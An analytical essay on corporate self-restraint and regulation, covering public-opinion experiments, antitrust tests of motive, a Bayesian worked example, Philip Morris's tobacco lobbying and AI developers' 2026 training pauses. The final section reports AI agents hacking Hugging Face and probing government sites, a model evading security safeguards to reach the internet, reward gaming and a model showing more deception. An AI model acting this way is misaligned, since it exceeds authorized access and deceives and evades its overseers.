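An average effect close to zero can hide opposite effects on different people. Dana and Nadler found that the effect depended on a person's political orientation, and *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) found a similar split in a survey of 2,112 Swiss citizens. Some read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to sell more electric vehicles. Others read the same text followed by an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how much they do for the environment. A comparison group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure.

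Support for government action fell among people on the political left and people with strong environmental views after they read about the voluntary efforts. It rose slightly on the right, though not significantly. Kolcava did not randomly assign people's political views, so something else about these groups could explain the difference. If the pattern is real, it matters more than the average effect, because the people whose support fell are the most likely to campaign for a rule.

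The accusation of greenwashing damaged the companies' standing but did not produce much demand for regulation. People who saw the accusation rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the comparison group did. Their support for strict rules or mandatory progress reports did not differ significantly from that group's. Exposing a shallow program therefore does not guarantee that the public will ask for something stronger. One possible reason is that most people had already made up their minds about plastic waste, since support for strict rules was high from the start.

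Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, offer another possible reason why reactions differ. Among 1,677 Swiss citizens, those who thought companies and the state generally help each other were more favorable to self-regulation. Those who thought each gets in the other's way tended to want either companies or the state to take charge. Some people may therefore see news of a voluntary program as a first step, while others see it as a replacement for the law.

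What is being regulated also matters. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) examined companies' conduct in foreign countries, which people don't see every day as they do bottles and supermarket packaging.

### What people say and what they will do

Nearly all of these experiments measure what people say they support, not whether they would spend time or money on a political fight, which is the important decision in the theory of forestalling. After a reassuring announcement, someone could still favor a rule in every survey but decide that it is no longer worth a donation or an evening at a public meeting. A survey could therefore miss the effect that the industry wanted.

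*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) came closer to measuring costly action. Shortly before a real Swiss referendum on a climate law, the researchers offered some participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, and recorded political donations as well as voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for the law and may have increased it slightly. A repeat of the experiment in the United Kingdom gave similar results. This is good evidence against the idea that private action makes people feel they have done enough. But the participants were acting for themselves, and people may respond differently when they learn that a company has acted.

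### Public opinion on AI rules

Several recent surveys ask whether people would rather have governments or companies oversee AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they favored safety or innovation, put governments or technology firms in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favored safety rather than innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it put governments rather than firms in charge.

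The small preference for government regulation came from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People had no clear preference overall for AI in the workplace, but they wanted governments in charge for policing and warfare.

The gap is much wider when American pollsters ask the question by itself. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22 percent, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24 percent. The two kinds of result are compatible, since people may readily say they want government oversight when asked about nothing else, but give it less weight when they must also choose between safety and innovation.

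Many Americans also distrust what AI companies propose for themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June. Of these, 43 percent said the regulations that AI companies had recommended were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9 percent said they were mainly to protect the public. Another 15 percent thought the companies had both aims equally, and a third said they did not know enough to answer. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, people trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic and the government were in a public dispute over a new model at the time, which may have affected the answers.

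A costly restraint might make a company more trusted, but the evidence on whether trust would weaken the demand for rules is mixed. In most of its analyses, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the AI industry more were less supportive of both mild and strong regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. Both results are correlations. In the Coca-Cola experiment, where researchers controlled what people read, the company gained credibility but support for the bill stayed the same.

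None of these AI surveys tests how a voluntary commitment affects public opinion. A direct test would tell a random half of the respondents that a developer had halted a training run, vary whether its competitors had done the same, and then ask everyone about a mandatory rule. Going by the environmental experiments, a halt by one company would probably move average support up or down by a few points, far too few to reverse a lead of 65 to 22. The halt could still matter if legislators or campaigners, who follow the subject more closely, took it as a reason to wait.

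### Effects and intentions

Even a large effect on public opinion would not show why a company had restrained itself. Participants in the experiments respond to a description the researchers wrote, and they would respond the same way whether a real company's managers were sincere or calculating. A company that restrained itself purely out of concern, and would welcome a law, could unintentionally weaken demand for that law.

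Conversely, managers may adopt a voluntary program to forestall regulation even if the program changes nobody's mind. They act on what they expect to happen, and they may never have heard of a replication that found no effect.

The pollution records have the same limitation. Even if the membership figures measure the threat of regulation, and firms cut their releases because of that threat, the records don't show the firms' motives. Some may have hoped to prevent a rule, others may have been preparing for one they thought certain, and a firm with unusually clean technology may have wanted the rule to pass. All three kinds of firm would have cut their releases most in the states where regulation was most likely.

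## How an observer can tell the motives apart

An observer learns very little about a company's motive from seeing it adopt a costly restraint while legislators are considering a rule. A firm that hopes to raise its rivals' costs would restrain itself then to make the rule more likely, and a firm that hopes to forestall the rule would do so to make it less likely. Either firm would publicize the restraint, because one that nobody hears about cannot influence a law. Managers who sincerely fear a danger may also act then, since the events that alarm them often alarm legislators too.

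Several explanations predict the same observations, which economists call an identification problem. More observations of the same kind do not help an observer choose between them. The observer has to look at conduct for which the motives predict different things, such as what the firm does when a bill comes up for a vote.

### Why the cost of a restraint proves little

In antitrust law, some courts and scholars treat a dominant firm's sacrifice of profit as evidence that it meant to weaken competition, whereas many people see a large sacrifice as a sign of sincerity. Under the profit-sacrifice test, a dominant firm's conduct is suspect if it would have lost money had it not weakened competition. *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard* (Salop, 2006) gives the example of a firm that expects to earn $700 and considers a step that would reduce its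 profit to $600 if its only rival survived, but raise it to $900 if the rival left the market. The firm would not risk the $100 loss unless it expected the rival to leave, so a court can infer that driving the rival out was its purpose.

Salop accepts that a sacrifice can be evidence of purpose but argues that it is a poor test of whether conduct harms consumers. Raising rivals' costs often requires no sacrifice, and measuring a sacrifice requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. In another of Salop's examples, a dominant firm sells 500 units for $60 each, at a cost of $50 each, and pays suppliers to cut off its closest competitor. It can then sell 600 units at $100. If it pays the suppliers $3,000, it fails the sacrifice test, because the extra 100 units would have added only $1,000 in profit at the old price. If it pays $500, the result depends on whether the court counts that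 $1,000 as legitimate profit. Customers pay $40 more per unit in both cases.

The same difficulty arises when a company withholds a product. The company's loss depends on how well the product would have sold, which it knows much better than outsiders do, and it may have reason to exaggerate that loss.

A firm's sacrifice is also weaker evidence of its purpose when the firm may be sincerely concerned. A court can treat a loss as an investment in weaker competition only if it assumes that the firm maximizes profit, and here that assumption is in dispute. Managers might give up $100 million either to obtain a favorable rule or on principle.

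An observer can still use cost to rule out some strategic explanations. If a restraint costs $50 million and could plausibly change a rule's probability by only five percentage points, a firm with much less than $1 billion at stake must have had another reason or made a mistake.

Salop also argues that courts should judge a firm by what it could reasonably have foreseen when it acted. An observer should judge motives the same way. Xcel Energy, for example, did not foresee its gains from Colorado's renewable energy requirement, so those gains are not evidence of what it intended.

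### Where the predictions differ

The table compares how each motive would tend to make a firm act. The predictions for sincere concern are the least certain because sincere people disagree about which laws would help.

| What to observe | Raising rivals' costs | Forestalling | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on binding law after the restraint | Supports it | Opposes it or calls it unnecessary | Usually supports it |
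| Strictness of the law sought, relative to the restraint | About the same | Weaker, or no law at all | The same or stricter |
| Who would bear the law's cost | Mainly competitors and newcomers | Nobody, or every firm lightly | Whoever causes the harm, including the firm |
| Whether the firm asks peers to join voluntarily | Rarely | Yes, as many as possible | Yes |
| Whether it shares safety methods | No, or only for a fee | Yes, with firms whose conduct could provoke a law | Yes, widely |
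| Timing relative to bills | While officials are deciding what the rule will require | Before a campaign grows, or when a law is close | When evidence of danger appears |
| What happens once the threat of a rule passes | The restraint ends | The restraint ends | The restraint lasts as long as the danger |
| Share prices on news that makes the rule likelier | The firm's rises and its rivals' fall | The firm's falls, usually with its rivals' | No clear prediction |

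A firm that restrains itself for ordinary commercial reasons, such as a product that is not ready or would not sell, has no particular reason to care about the law. Its restraint should end when the commercial obstacle does, whatever legislators are doing.

#### What the firm wants from the law

The two strategies differ most clearly in the firm's position on binding law. A firm that wants a rule eventually has to ask for it, while a forestalling firm restrains itself to avoid one. Sincere managers would usually want the law to bind competitors who are less careful, though they may think a particular bill is badly designed.

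The easiest way for a firm to fake support for regulation is to praise it in general while opposing every actual bill. A firm can also oppose regulation through others. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how the cigarette maker Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to fight a Massachusetts rule on disclosing ingredients. A firm may even hide its support. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) recounts that Philip Morris publicly criticized two early tobacco regulation bills while privately rallying support for them, to avoid appearing to dictate to Congress. A firm's lobbying on specific bills and the groups it pays are therefore better evidence of its motives than its speeches.

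The strictness of the law a firm seeks is harder to interpret. A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs has reason to ask for a law that requires roughly what it already does, since a weaker law would not burden them and a stricter one might burden the firm too much. A sincere firm may want a law stricter than its own restraint, because competition limits how far it can go alone. An insincere firm could imitate it by supporting a bill that sounds strict but that it expects officials to enforce weakly. Barker quotes a nineteenth-century railroad president, Charles Adams Jr., who thought that any bill would produce the desired results "in the hands of the right men." An observer would therefore need to check who will enforce the law, what exceptions it contains and how easily companies can challenge it in court.

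An observer needs cost estimates for each firm to work out who would bear the burden of a rule. A company can disguise a lopsided rule by pointing to its own large compliance bill, or by proposing a uniform requirement that only its competitors would find difficult. But an uneven burden does not prove a hidden motive, because a genuine safety rule will usually cost careless firms more, as they have more to fix. An observer learns more from whether the company also accepts provisions that would hurt mainly itself.

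#### How the firm treats its peers

A firm trying to forestall regulation wants every firm to join its voluntary program, because a partial program is less likely to prevent a law. A sincere firm wants others to join because more participation means less harm. A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs would like them to adopt an expensive standard voluntarily, but it can rarely expect them to agree, and a successful voluntary program might make a law requiring the standard seem unnecessary.

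Such a firm could still invite its competitors to join on terms they are sure to refuse, and then cite their refusal as the reason for a law. Observers can check whether it negotiates seriously and offers easier terms after the first refusal.

If a firm shares its safety methods for free, that is strong evidence that it isn't trying to raise rivals' costs, because it is giving away the kind of advantage that Unocal protected with patents. A firm trying to forestall regulation has a reason to share, because sharing helps the least willing firms in the industry meet a common standard. But a company can pretend to share by publishing a general description without the details that make the method work, or by publishing everything and keeping the patent. The best check is whether competitors have used the method successfully without paying.

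#### When the restraint begins and ends

A firm seeking to shape a rule has the most to gain while officials are still deciding what the rule will require. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, firms are most likely to forestall regulation early in the life of an issue or when a law is close. Sincere managers, by contrast, respond to evidence such as an accident or a worrying test result. But a company can easily manipulate the timing of its announcement, for example by holding back news of a hazard until a committee is about to meet. Timing can also mislead when nobody manipulates it, since a serious accident may prompt both a sincere restraint and a bill. If investigators later learn when the company first knew of the danger, the time between that date and the restraint is more useful evidence than the time between the restraint and the bill.

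If legislators lose interest, neither strategy benefits the firm any longer, so a restraint that outlasts the threat of regulation is evidence of sincerity or of an ordinary commercial benefit. This evidence may take years to appear, and it never appears if a law makes the restraint compulsory. A strategic firm may also keep its restraint because it expects the threat to return, or keep the program's name while quietly doing less. A sincere firm may drop its restraint because competitors are taking its customers, or because it believes it has solved the problem.

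#### What investors expect

Share prices are the hardest evidence for a firm to fake, though it can influence them through what it tells investors about compliance costs. They reflect how investors think a rule would affect profits, which is the gain or loss in the strategic return. They do not reveal the firm's motive, because a sincere company may also benefit from the law it wants. The results of share-price studies can depend heavily on the dates a researcher chooses, as the dispute over the cotton dust standard shows, and such studies are impossible for companies without traded shares.

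### A worked example

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine several observations from the table, since no single one settles the question. For each new observation, the observer multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing that observation if the explanation is true, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the observer considers only three motives, raising rivals' costs, forestalling regulation and sincere concern, and gives each a starting probability of one third. The firm then lobbies for a binding law and later shares its safety methods freely. All the likelihoods in the table are invented.

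| | Raising rivals' costs | Forestalling | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance that such a firm lobbies for binding law | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability after it lobbies | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Chance that such a firm shares its methods freely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability after it also shares | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, the first update only requires dividing each likelihood by their total of 1.4. Raising rivals' costs becomes the leading explanation, at 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 0.57. For the second update, multiplying 0.57 by 0.1, 0.07 by 0.5 and 0.36 by 0.6 gives about 0.057, 0.036 and 0.214. Dividing by their total of 0.307 raises sincere concern to 0.70. (The final figures add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

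The lobbying is evidence against the motive of forestalling regulation, but it does little to distinguish a sincere firm from one that wants to burden its competitors. Sharing distinguishes them well, because a sincere firm is six times as likely to share.

The calculation assumes that the two observations are independent once the motive is known, meaning that among firms with the same motive, those that lobby for a law are as likely as the others to share their methods. This may be false, because a firm that lobbies for a law to burden its rivals may share some methods to make its campaign look sincere. If the chance that such a firm shares is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the final probabilities are 0.48 for raising rivals' costs, 0.07 for forestalling regulation and 0.45 for sincere concern, so the observer should be almost evenly divided between the first and the last.

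The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An observer who began with 0.6 for raising rivals' costs and 0.2 each for forestalling regulation and sincere concern would end with 0.41, 0.08 and 0.51 respectively. The list of explanations has to be complete as well. If the observer added ordinary commercial reasons, gave all four explanations a starting probability of one quarter, and thought a firm with commercial reasons had a 0.3 chance of doing each thing, sincere concern would end at 0.58 instead of 0.70.

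Even if 0.70 is the right figure, the firm has another motive in three in ten such cases. How to treat the firm depends on which mistake would be worse. A regulator who trusts a strategic firm may write a bad rule on its advice, while one who distrusts a sincere firm may ignore a useful warning.

### When one restraint serves several motives

A light law can serve both strategies at once if it burdens competitors and also keeps a stricter law from passing. Suppose the light law would be worth $40 million to a firm and the stricter one would cost it $100 million. A restraint costing $5 million raises the probability of the light law by 0.3 and lowers that of the stricter one by 0.2. The firm's expected gain is $12 million from the first change and $20 million from the second. Its net expected gain is $27 million, and either change alone would have justified the restraint.

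An observer can learn more in such a case from how the firm reacts to amendments. If the firm loses interest in the bill after an amendment removes the extra burden on competitors, it was probably counting on that burden. If it drops its support after an amendment lets the states or a later regulator go further, it probably wanted the bill as a shield. A sincere firm should accept an amendment allowing stricter rules more readily than a forestalling firm would.

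Self-interest can also coincide with sincere concern, a pattern the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and they gave politicians a respectable public reason for the laws. Bootleggers had a financial interest in keeping the laws, which closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not have to cooperate.

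In Yandle's example, different people hold the two motives, but one company can employ both kinds of people. Its researchers may want a restraint because they fear what a product could do, while its lobbyists see how a rule might hurt competitors. Even one executive may have both reasons. It then makes more sense to ask whether the company would have acted without one of them than to ask which one it had.

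Suppose a restraint costs a firm $25 million, the firm expects to gain $20 million from the restraint's effect on a rule, and its managers would give up $10 million of profit to prevent the harm. Neither reason is enough by itself, but together they are. If the expected gain were $30 million, the managers' concern would make no difference to the decision. The managers could still describe their concern truthfully, and observers could not tell from the restraint that the concern had been unnecessary.

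Legislators can often judge a bill without knowing why a company supports it, since a rule that profits its supporters may still be a good one. But the motive helps to predict whether the company would continue to restrain itself without a law, and it affects how far to trust what the company tells officials about costs and dangers.

### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

Observers can rarely check their inferences about a company's motives against its private reasoning. Philip Morris is an exception because lawsuits made many of the tobacco industry's internal documents public.

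In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that they delivered a drug. Philip Morris and other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency that power. Barker dates Philip Morris's change of policy to February 2000, the month before the ruling. The company then lobbied for a law giving the FDA authority over tobacco, which Congress passed in June 2009.

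#### What outsiders could see

Philip Morris supported a binding law that its two largest competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed. They had reason to expect the law to hurt them more than Philip Morris. Limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from Marlboro, Philip Morris's leading brand. The bill that became law also required FDA approval for a new product unless it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale or only a minor modification of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) add in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that the law exempted products on the market by February 15, 2007. They argue that even a law ideal for public health would have favored Philip Morris, because it would have tended to preserve the company's position as market leader.

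Competitors made the same accusation. Oneindia (2007) reported that some called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, an R.J. Reynolds spokesman described it as the most anti-competitive bill in decades. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco giants sue to block law* reported that competitors challenged the law in court after it passed.

On this evidence, raising rivals' costs looks like the obvious explanation. Under the likelihoods in the worked example, Philip Morris's lobbying alone would have reduced the probability of the forestalling motive to 0.07.

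#### What the documents showed

The documents gave much more weight to preventing a stricter law. In 1998 a Philip Morris lawyer, Mark Berlind, wrote a confidential paper recommending that the company support limited regulation. Landman, who studied tobacco industry documents, quotes it at length. Berlind warned that the FDA had to ban drugs and medical devices it did not find safe and effective, so its authority over tobacco "could ultimately lead to a new Prohibition" unless Congress changed the law. He proposed that the government prevent manufacturers from adding to the inherent risks of smoking and keep consumers informed of those risks, while leaving adults free to smoke.

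Glantz and colleagues think Philip Morris also hoped to shift legal responsibility for those dangers away from itself. According to Barker, the company thought regulation was inevitable and preferred to settle the terms with a Republican Congress before a Democratic one could write something harsher. It was forestalling a strict law by helping to pass a milder one. The invented likelihood of 0.1 that a forestalling firm would lobby for binding law does not account for this.

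Philip Morris's reputation was another important motive. Its stock market value had fallen by $83.2 billion in 1998 and 1999, and since 1996 it had been carrying out Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its image as a responsible business. In a 2001 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*, a public relations firm told the company that its competitors would probably oppose FDA regulation, and that this would help it stand out as "a good corporate citizen." The firm welcomed their opposition because it would improve Philip Morris's image, and did not mention the competitors' costs.

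Barker also argues that the law would keep new companies out of the market, but supports this claim with Stigler's general theory rather than a company document. Philip Morris may well have expected to gain market share, but the evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence that it wanted to avoid a stricter law and improve its reputation.

#### Which predictions held up

The strictness of the law Philip Morris sought was a better guide to its motives than its support for regulation. In 2001 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called a bill the company supported "the tobacco industry's bill" and said every major public health organization opposed it. Negotiations over another bill failed in 2003, and Philip Morris blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA be able to ban cigarettes. In *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*, the campaign's president,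 Myers (2003), called that explanation completely false. By the next year the two sides had agreed on a bill, which the Congressional Research Service (2004) described as the product of months of negotiations to balance their interests. The law that finally passed let the FDA reduce nicotine but not eliminate it or ban cigarettes.

The company's reaction to changes in the bill is also evidence of its motive. One of its conditions for supporting FDA regulation was federal preemption, a national law overriding state laws, to limit the damages smokers could win in state courts. When a draft in 2000 left this protection out, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power to kill the bill. Barker takes this account from the lobbyist's own report to colleagues. A company that mainly wanted to burden its competitors would have had less reason to insist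 on protection from lawsuits, because that protection would have helped its competitors too.

Philip Morris went on seeking a law for nine years after the Supreme Court's decision removed the immediate danger of FDA regulation. According to the documents, it persisted because it expected Congress to act eventually and thought delay would make the result worse. An observer relying on the table would have mistaken this persistence for a sign of sincerity. To avoid that mistake, the observer would have had to ask whether Philip Morris itself believed that the threat had passed.

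The case is less helpful on self-restraint, because Philip Morris mainly lobbied and gave up few sales, though it did run voluntary programs. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, found that soon after 1998, concerns about regulation led its youth smoking prevention department to start funding programs to help young people quit. Barker notes that the company's antismoking efforts improved its reputation even though a legal settlement with the states required them.

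#### Whether the company was also sincere

In public, Philip Morris gave reasons that were partly commercial. In a letter to legislators, it said regulation would bring stability, consistency and predictability. Berlind, by then a senior lawyer at its parent company, told the trade press that supporting legislation to reduce the harm from smoking would strengthen the company's reputation as the most responsible cigarette manufacturer. These statements were more candid than an appeal to public health alone, but neither the company nor Berlind mentioned the fear of a ban that Berlind had described in 1998.

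One finding from Philip Morris's own research counts against sincere concern for smokers' health. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports that in the company's surveys, 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes could be safe. A company worried mainly about smokers' health would have treated that as a serious drawback, though it might still have decided that the law would do more good than harm. Some health advocates did reach that conclusion about the bill. Barker reports that the American Lung Association's chief lobbyist, cynical at first, came to believe that Philip Morris had genuinely changed its aims.

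Internal documents are better evidence than public statements, but they reflect the jobs of the people who wrote them. Berlind was a lawyer advising on legal risk, and the public relations firm was proposing a campaign it hoped to run. An executive could have accepted both pieces of advice and also believed that regulation would make smoking less dangerous, without that belief appearing in either document.

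## What AI developers paused in 2026 and which rules were in prospect

So far, most of the evidence on the AI pauses of 2026 is public, unlike in the Philip Morris case. It consists of company posts, executives' statements and press reports, which differ on some points.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The stages of training include pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A developer can halt a stage that is under way, delay the start of one, or withhold a finished model, and the two companies did all three in 2026.

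The August and September training halts followed incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, acted on outside computer systems in ways nobody had authorized.

| Disclosed | Company | What it paused | How long | Stated condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
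| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | More evidence of alignment and tested safeguards |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitoring and, in some cases, manual review |
| September 25–26 | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | About four weeks | Confidence in additional safeguards |
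| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Had failed to meet the company's alignment standards |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security by January |

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Neither company said any of these pauses depended on competitors pausing too.

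### The employees' letter and OpenAI's August pauses

At the end of July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counted more than 1,100 signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours.

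The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The letter did not commit any company to a pause.

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

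OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed the two-week halt and the hold on its largest run. The company attributed both to rapid progress in its own research, the evidence about Astra, and a July break-in by its agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did some work on Astra that met the new security requirements. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) adds that work on customer products also continued.

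The hold on Astra was short. OpenAI launched the model about a month after the company first said it was slowing down. The launch came days before a September 6 essay in which Pachocki called for coordinated limits on AI development, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

### Anthropic's summer pause

The day after OpenAI's post, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause.

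Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practices tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. Nolan describes this as a pause in the training of unreleased models, which is broader than Anthropic's account. The company does not report stopping pre-training or lower-risk reinforcement learning.

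Anthropic also described interruptions that preceded the employees' letter and the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of them. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

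### September's statements and OpenAI's second halt

On September 12 the heads of four competing developers endorsed slower progress within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work.

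The statements committed the companies to less than the word "slowdown" suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that began the exchange, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." The essay set out three steps. Anthropic would take the first immediately by giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, needed coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needed coordination with governments such as China's.

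Altman said OpenAI would adopt the first step too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Kanchwala's later *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman likewise said pacing did not mean stopping.

Two weeks after these statements, OpenAI halted the training of its latest models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing on September 25 that it was reviewing unexpected behavior by its agents on federal government websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays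 model training, urges AI guardrails*, instead attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Both incidents may have contributed.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart of training to October 23, after OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access.

OpenAI also withheld a model during the halt. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz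 recorded in *AI #195*, so the gap lasted at most two months.

### Anthropic's delay of pre-training

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and "the quality of its alignment" (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said it was not a response to any particular incident.

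Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security. The essay also disclosed that the company had held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse detectors, and had limited internal use of one frontier model until it could test that model further.

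Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described the waiting period, which restricts only that use, as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

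Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation wholly inadequate. He supposes that once AI systems can improve themselves, six more generations of Claude would reach a dangerous level of capability. If so, the waits would add up to 12 weeks of delay, or less if Anthropic found other useful work for its researchers and computers during them.

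### What the companies' frameworks required

Both companies had published rules for when they would stop, and both had made some allowance for competitors that did not. Forlini reports that OpenAI's rules, called the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pause development when a model reached the "Critical" threshold. The slowdown on Astra therefore at least partly followed an existing commitment, although OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out capabilities at that level.

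In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. To do so, it would have to confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the break-in.

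Before any of the summer's events, Anthropic weakened its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

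The revised policy still provides for delay when Anthropic has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe, but the company may go ahead once the lead is gone. In his September essay, Amodei applied similar reasoning to countries, arguing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general stop but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He presented the company's new measures as voluntary first steps toward legislation, not as something its policy already required.

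### What a pause costs

How much a pause sets a company back depends first on how far ahead it is. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because the gap between American developers is seldom more than a few months, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. These figures come from the company and are upper limits, not estimates of the usual lead.

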